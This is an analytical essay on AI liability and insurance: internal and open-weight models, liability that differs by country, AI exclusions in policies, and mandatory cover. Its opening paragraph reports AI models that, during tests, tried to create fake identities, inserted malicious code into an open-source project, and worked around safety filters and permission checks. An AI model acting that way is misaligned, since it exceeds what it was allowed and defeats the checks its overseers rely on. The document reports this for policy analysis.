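Keeping a model internal prevents some harms, since criminals cannot ask it for help unless they steal it or break in. It does much less to prevent harms from a model that acts on its own. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. A company that checks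 100 million outputs a year could still have thousands of such cases.

Internal use can also affect customers later, because a flaw in an unreleased model could pass into the products a company sells if the company uses that model to write code or generate training data. Careful testing might catch the flaw, but an unreleased model has no outside users, who often find problems first.

The employees in Mills's account worried about controlling the models, and liability does not appear to have prompted the debate. But if strict liability applied only once a model was released, companies would also have a financial reason to keep a dangerous model internal.

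### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot choose the setting in which the model is used, and most setting-specific safeguards stop working. Safety training comes with the weights, but a skilled user can weaken it by retraining the model. The effects of filtering the training data may last longer, because a user would have to teach the model what it never learned.

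A licence can set geographical limits but cannot enforce them by itself. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, denied people and companies based in the EU rights over the models that could process images. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. It kept a similar exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, and the Chinese company Tencent has also excluded the EU in licences for some of its models.

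Meta's exclusion for Llama 3.2's image models did not cover people who used products containing them. A clinic in Lyon could not lawfully build a chatbot on the models, but its patients could use one built by an American company. The licence therefore protected Meta more than Europeans. Once the files were online, a company willing to break the licence could still copy them.

Strict liability for hosted models, which run on the developer's servers, could push customers towards downloadable ones. If a developer adds $80,000 a year to a clinic's fee to cover its own liability, the clinic may switch to a free model that is nearly as good and that it can run itself. Its patients would then lose the developer's filters and monitoring, and possibly the only defendant with enough money to compensate them.

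When a developer publishes a model's weights, nearly every precaution it takes applies to users everywhere. If it faced strict liability in a large market, it would have to make every copy safer or stop publishing, because it could not keep dangerous copies out of that market. A safer model would also benefit users in countries with no AI liability law. If the developer stopped publishing, those countries would lose a free model because of a law elsewhere.

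Developers might also move their hardware, and some companies want to put it in orbit. Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), an opinion piece by an executive of an orbital computing company, argues that data on a satellite should fall under the law of the country where the satellite is registered.

### Has liability changed where companies offer AI?

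The withdrawals from Italy and the EU, the Illinois therapy ban and the American export order all involved regulation, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of liability. A regulator can forbid a product until the company complies, whereas a company facing liability can keep selling and pay for the harm. Regulation is therefore more likely to take a product off the market, while liability should more often lead to higher prices or extra safeguards.

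In May 2022 Meta switched off its face-tracking filters, such as those that add cartoon ears to a selfie, in Texas and Illinois. It said it wanted to avoid litigation under the states' biometric data laws, although it denied that the filters used facial recognition. In Illinois, people can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation without showing any loss, so a million successful claims could cost $1 billion. Meta later began restoring the filters for users who gave their consent. This is good evidence that a large company will vary a product by state because of potential damages. But those damages were fixed sums for privacy violations, which can be far larger than the harm. Companies would have less reason to withdraw features under a rule that made them pay only for actual injuries.

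A legal threat in one country can also change a product everywhere. After the Australian mayor threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false bribery story, OpenAI apparently blocked the chatbot from producing answers that contained the mayor's name. American users were affected too. OpenAI could probably have limited the block to Australia, but a separate Australian version was hardly worth the trouble. If a safeguard costs little and few customers miss what it removes, it may therefore protect people everywhere, even when the developer could easily vary it by country.

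Other changes have mixed causes. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after several families sued the company. Regulators had also questioned the company, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the reason.

Late implementation of the EU's product liability directive may offer a cleaner test of liability's effect. After 9 December 2026, a chatbot will face the same EU rules on AI, privacy and competition in every member state, but Austria may still lack the new liability law. If a developer offered a medical feature in Austria and withheld it from countries that had implemented the directive on time, liability would be the most likely explanation. Most developers probably won't vary their products this way, since maintaining a separate version for a few months may cost more than the damages they would avoid.

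## How insurers respond to AI liability

A developer that keeps selling a medical feature in a country with strict liability can insure itself against claims. Its insurer decides what to charge, which accidents to cover and what the developer must do to stay insured. Those decisions can strengthen or remove the safety incentives that liability creates.

### When insurance makes a company more careful

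Suppose a safety test costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of claims. An uninsured developer that can pay its claims runs the test, because doing so saves $2 million. If an insurer covers every claim for a fixed premium, the developer has no financial reason to run the test. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard.

The insurer can restore the incentive by charging $3 million less to developers that run the test, or by refusing to cover those that don't. Either way, it has to know whether the developer ran the test, roughly how many claims the test prevents, and whether the developer has changed the model since. If it can't find this out, it can instead require the developer to pay part of each loss. In this example, the test is worth running only if the developer pays at least a third of its claims, and a small company may be unable to pay a third of a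 large claim.

A risk-based premium can make a company with few assets, like the thinly funded subsidiary in the two-setting example, more careful than liability alone would.

Insurers can check some AI precautions much more easily than others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers share data with their customers' insurers, such as whether a customer has switched its content filters on. An insurer could check a filter setting almost instantly, but finding out whether safety training worked requires testing the model itself. Insurers that give discounts only for precautions they can easily check will therefore favour a filter for one country over training that protects people everywhere. Regular independent tests would reduce this bias, because insurers could then reward developers for safer models, whatever methods they used.

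### Pricing strict and fault-based liability

Strict liability is easier to price in one respect, because the insurer has to estimate how much harm a model will cause but not what a court will consider careful. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm a year in each of two countries. In the strict country the insurer expects to pay $10 million. In the fault country it expects to pay $2 million if a fifth of claims succeed, but $5 million if a new ruling means that half of them do. In this example, strict liability makes the expected payout more predictable but two to five times as large.

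Strict liability laws are less predictable in practice than in theory. For example, courts have yet to decide what counts as a defect in an AI model under the new EU directive. Trout finds that under any liability rule, insurers need the law to change slowly so they can tell which claims they will face and which safety measures are worth paying for. Research on the near collapse of American liability insurance in the 1970s and 1980s supports this finding.

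### One developer, two premiums

Suppose a developer supplies 1,000 clinics in country A, which has strict liability, and 1,000 in country B, where it pays for only a fifth of the harm. The table leaves out the insurer's own costs and profit:

| Per clinic, per year | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected claims against the developer | $10,000 | $2,000 |
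| Premium if the insurer prices by country | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Premium if the insurer charges a single rate | $6,000 | $6,000 |

If the insurer prices by country, the developer pays $8,000 less to insure its service to a clinic in B than to one in A, although patients face the same danger. Shipowners' clubs similarly added a surcharge to tanker cover for American voyages. Suppose the developer has enough staff to serve only one more clinic, which would earn it $12,000 in A or $5,000 in B before insurance. After the premium it makes $2,000 in A or $3,000 in B, so it chooses B. Once the harm to patients is included, serving the clinic in B produces a net loss to society of $5,000, while serving the one in A would have produced a net gain of $2,000.

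At the single rate, the developer would make $6,000 in A and lose $1,000 in B, so it would choose A. But its business in B would then subsidise its business in A by $4 million a year, making A look safer than it is. A clinic in A that earned the developer $7,000 would seem worth serving, even though it caused $10,000 of harm.

The single rate may not last either, because a rival insurer could offer to cover B alone for $2,000 a clinic. Even without a rival, an insurer with only this one customer will recalculate the rate when clinics move, so the developer gets its $8,000 back at the next renewal. If ten identical developers shared the pool, the one that moved a clinic would receive only a tenth of that saving, $800.

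Under both pricing methods, the insurer ignores the harm that B's law leaves with the victims. If a shared precaution cut harm by a tenth at every clinic, it would prevent $2 million of harm a year but only $1.2 million of claims. Even an insurer that knew everything about the model would offer a discount of no more than $1.2 million, because accurate pricing can only pass on the incentives that the liability rule creates.

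### What insurers achieved in other industries

Trout argues that insurance makes an activity safer than liability alone only if precautions were already too low for a reason the insurer can correct. Insurers therefore add little where customers already reward safety, and they add the most where rare disasters harm third parties. Companies tend to underestimate such disasters and underinvest in safety research that would also help their rivals. A specialised insurer can pay for that research because it covers several of the companies that benefit.

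Some of the best evidence comes from leaking fuel tanks. Michigan used to pay for clean-ups from a public fund, which gave owners little reason to replace old tanks. When the fund closed, owners had to buy private insurance, whose premiums depended on the condition of their tanks. A 2011 study by Yin, Kunreuther and White, which Trout cites, found that this change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Trout also cites an American study of car insurance in which drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. These drivers volunteered, so others might respond less.

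In other cases, insurance has worked badly. Research on car insurance has found that wider cover led to more deaths, and insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies pollute more. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly taught them how to avoid lawsuits rather than how to treat workers fairly.

Competition can also make insurers less demanding. Trout and colleagues think that cyber insurers could have insisted on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, much earlier than they did. No insurer wanted to be the one with inconvenient requirements while they were all competing hard for customers. Ransomware losses then surged in 2020 and 2021, and premiums jumped.

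The successes tend to involve insurers that specialise in one industry, or mutuals, which their policyholders own. Large policies also help, since people in the industry told Trout that insurers give much more attention to policies above about $100 million. Nuclear insurers, for example, employ engineers who inspect the plants. These conditions are plausible, but Trout assembled them from separate case studies that measured different things. They are more useful for identifying where insurance might help than for predicting how many accidents it would prevent.

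### Too little data about accidents

Insurers normally learn about a new risk by selling small policies and watching the claims. Trout and colleagues think this will work poorly for AI agents, because the length of tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. By the time a claim is settled, the model that caused it may be out of use.

From 2023 to 2025, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of use grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. These data are noisy and mix very different kinds of incident. But the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe, from an invented airline refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer that looked only at the falling rate could badly underestimate its future losses.

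Many AI failures leave little public trace. An agent may keep running normally while it produces plausible wrong answers, and companies often settle claims in private. Developers and deployers have detailed logs of their own failures but rarely share them. American insurers can legally pool claims data, but each hopes its private records will give it an advantage.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of incidents and governments to require reports of severe ones. They point to a project that began when malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s. Insurers let the anaesthetists' professional society analyse their confidential claims, and the society used the findings to write safety guidelines. Doctors who followed the guidelines paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000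 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved over the same years, so the decline can't all be attributed to the project.

If liability differs between countries, claims data alone would be a misleading measure of how dangerous a model is. In the clinic example, insurers would pay five times as much in A as in B, although the model was equally dangerous in both. An analyst who saw only the payments might advise the developer to add safeguards in A but not in B. Incident reports would correct this error if both countries required them and insurers could read them. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of that information goes only to regulators.

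### What insurers offered in 2026

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies, whose prices didn't account for it. American courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so many of these policies probably cover some AI accidents. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the silence could lead to disputed claims.

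Insurers have begun to resolve the uncertainty by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), a standard form that American insurers can add to product liability policies, removes cover for any bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A companion form does the same for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The law firm Fenwick describes a broader version that excludes all these harms. Insurers had asked for such forms, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and can choose whether to use them.

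The forms took effect in January 2026. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that more insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* notes that the broader form is starting to appear on policies. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability insurance, and most customers had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

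The product liability exclusion has no exception for careful companies, so a company can't regain its cover by adding safeguards. The exclusion also applies wherever the harm happens, so clinic accidents in A and B are both uninsured, although the developer would owe five times as much, on average, for one in A. Such an exclusion therefore makes strict settings less attractive to a developer than lenient ones, and gives it a stronger reason to take care wherever it has assets to lose.

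Ordinary policies also limit cover geographically, which companies may overlook. The standard American general liability policy covers some injuries abroad, but generally only if a court in the United States or Canada decides the claim or the insurer agrees to a settlement. An American start-up that sells a chatbot in France might have no cover if a patient sued there, even if its policy did not exclude AI.

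A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, as an add-on to an existing policy or as a separate one. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million on the separate policies, which are expensive and often narrow. They advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model, because three developers supply more than 80% of the business market and a defect in one model could produce thousands of claims at once.

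That advice protects insurers but could leave a serious gap in coverage. A start-up that is liable for its whole chatbot under the EU directive could have a policy that excludes the underlying model, the part it understands least. The start-up and its insurer might also disagree about whether the model or the start-up's instructions caused a mistake. Trout and colleagues accept that nobody could enforce such an exclusion without detailed logs.

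The largest developers rely partly on their own money. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). It also discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses without limit) and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for.

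Available cover is tiny compared with the accidents that worry AI researchers:

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Highest limit on separate AI policies in Trout and colleagues' 2026 survey of the market |
| $500 million | Level above which Trout expects insurers to stop offering cover for AI catastrophes |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| $20 billion | The most that any company could insure through all its policies, by Trout's estimate |
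| $50 billion | Loss beyond which Trout and colleagues expect virtually no private cover |
| Over $10 trillion | Health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States, their reference point for AI-assisted bioterrorism |

Most policies would not cover even a small part of the largest losses. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

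Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build an insurance market that speeds up AI adoption. Whether slower adoption is a loss depends on why insurance is unavailable or too expensive. If a hospital cannot afford insurance because a model often gives dangerous advice, the hospital should wait to use it. But if insurers refuse to cover a safe model because they have no data on it, patients miss out on a useful tool.

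### Should governments require insurance?

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to insure voluntarily. Texas tested one remedy when it required oil and gas producers to provide financial guarantees. Boomhower (2019, cited in Trout) found that small producers' environmental records improved substantially and that most of the production they gave up went to larger companies with better records. Higher liability had apparently encouraged small companies to enter the hazardous industries that Ringleb and Wiggins studied. Requiring insurance may be able to reverse that kind of shift of risk to small companies.

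Trout warns against requiring many AI companies to buy around $100 million of cover each. Under such a rule, Trout argues, insurers would spread their attention over too many customers and exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own). Trout would instead require the leading developers to carry a minimum of perhaps $2 billion each and would name catastrophes that insurers could not exclude.

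People in the industry told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Insurers probably wouldn't sell that much cover voluntarily, so developers would have to form a mutual insurer or the government would have to make insurers share the risk.

A $2 billion policy would barely change what a company worth hundreds of billions stands to lose. Trout recognises this and concludes that a lack of assets is not the main problem for the biggest developers. Insurance would help only if insurers noticed dangers the developers ignore, which is a lot to expect when most of the experts work for the developers. Schwarcz and Wolff, two critics whom Trout discusses, doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI company from a careless one, because cyber insurers have struggled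 to do the same. Trout replies that insurers could at least charge more for larger operations and riskier uses. That would limit the amount of risky activity but do little to make developers more careful.

An insurance requirement in one large country could help people elsewhere. An insurer covering a developer's accidents in A would have to test the shared model, and any flaw the developer fixed as a result would also be fixed in B. The insurer would have no reason to check filters that the developer used only in B. As with strict liability, people in B would lose this protection if the developer left A.

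No private insurer could cover the largest disasters, so Trout and colleagues also discuss a state backstop, in which the government pays for losses above a set level. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers suddenly stopped covering terrorism. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance terms of their loans, and large projects stopped until the federal government intervened. A backstop agreed in advance could prevent a similar panic after an AI disaster.

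A free backstop would subsidise dangerous work, much as the government's cover above launch companies' insurance does. Trout and colleagues report evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme has weakened incentives to take care. They suggest that governments could charge for the cover or require better security in return. A government would also have to decide whether to compensate foreign victims. If an American backstop paid only for harm in the United States, foreigners injured by the same model might have to rely on whatever assets the developer had left.

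### Safety engineers or lawyers

An insurer can reduce its costs by preventing accidents or by helping its customer defeat the victims' claims. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden, which made later breaches harder to prevent. Trout calls such legal manoeuvring the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail.

A split regime could lead the same insurer to fund safety measures in A and legal defense in B. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm a year in each country, and the developer again pays for all of it in A but a fifth in B. In B, the insurer could spend $500,000 on lawyers who halve the victims' success, which would save it $1 million in claims. Spending the same amount on a filter that cuts harm by a fifth would prevent $2 million of harm but save only $400,000 in claims, so the insurer hires the lawyers. In A, the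 same filter would save $2 million in claims. Lawyers would have less to argue about there, because the developer is liable however careful it was, although they could still dispute what caused an injury.

Spending on lawyers is less likely to displace precautions that protect people in both countries. A $500,000 safety measure that cut harm by a fifth in both would save the insurer $2.4 million and be worth buying even if the insurer also hired the lawyers. Safeguards that protect only people in the lenient country are the most likely to be displaced.

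Trout's plan for a single specialised insurer depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, an insurer that covered every leading developer could lose money by funding research that raised the industry's standards, since any developer that failed to keep up would be easier to sue. Under strict liability, the insurer would gain from the same research because preventing accidents would reduce claims. Congress or the states would probably need to replace negligence with strict liability, at least for catastrophes, before giving one insurer so much influence over safety.
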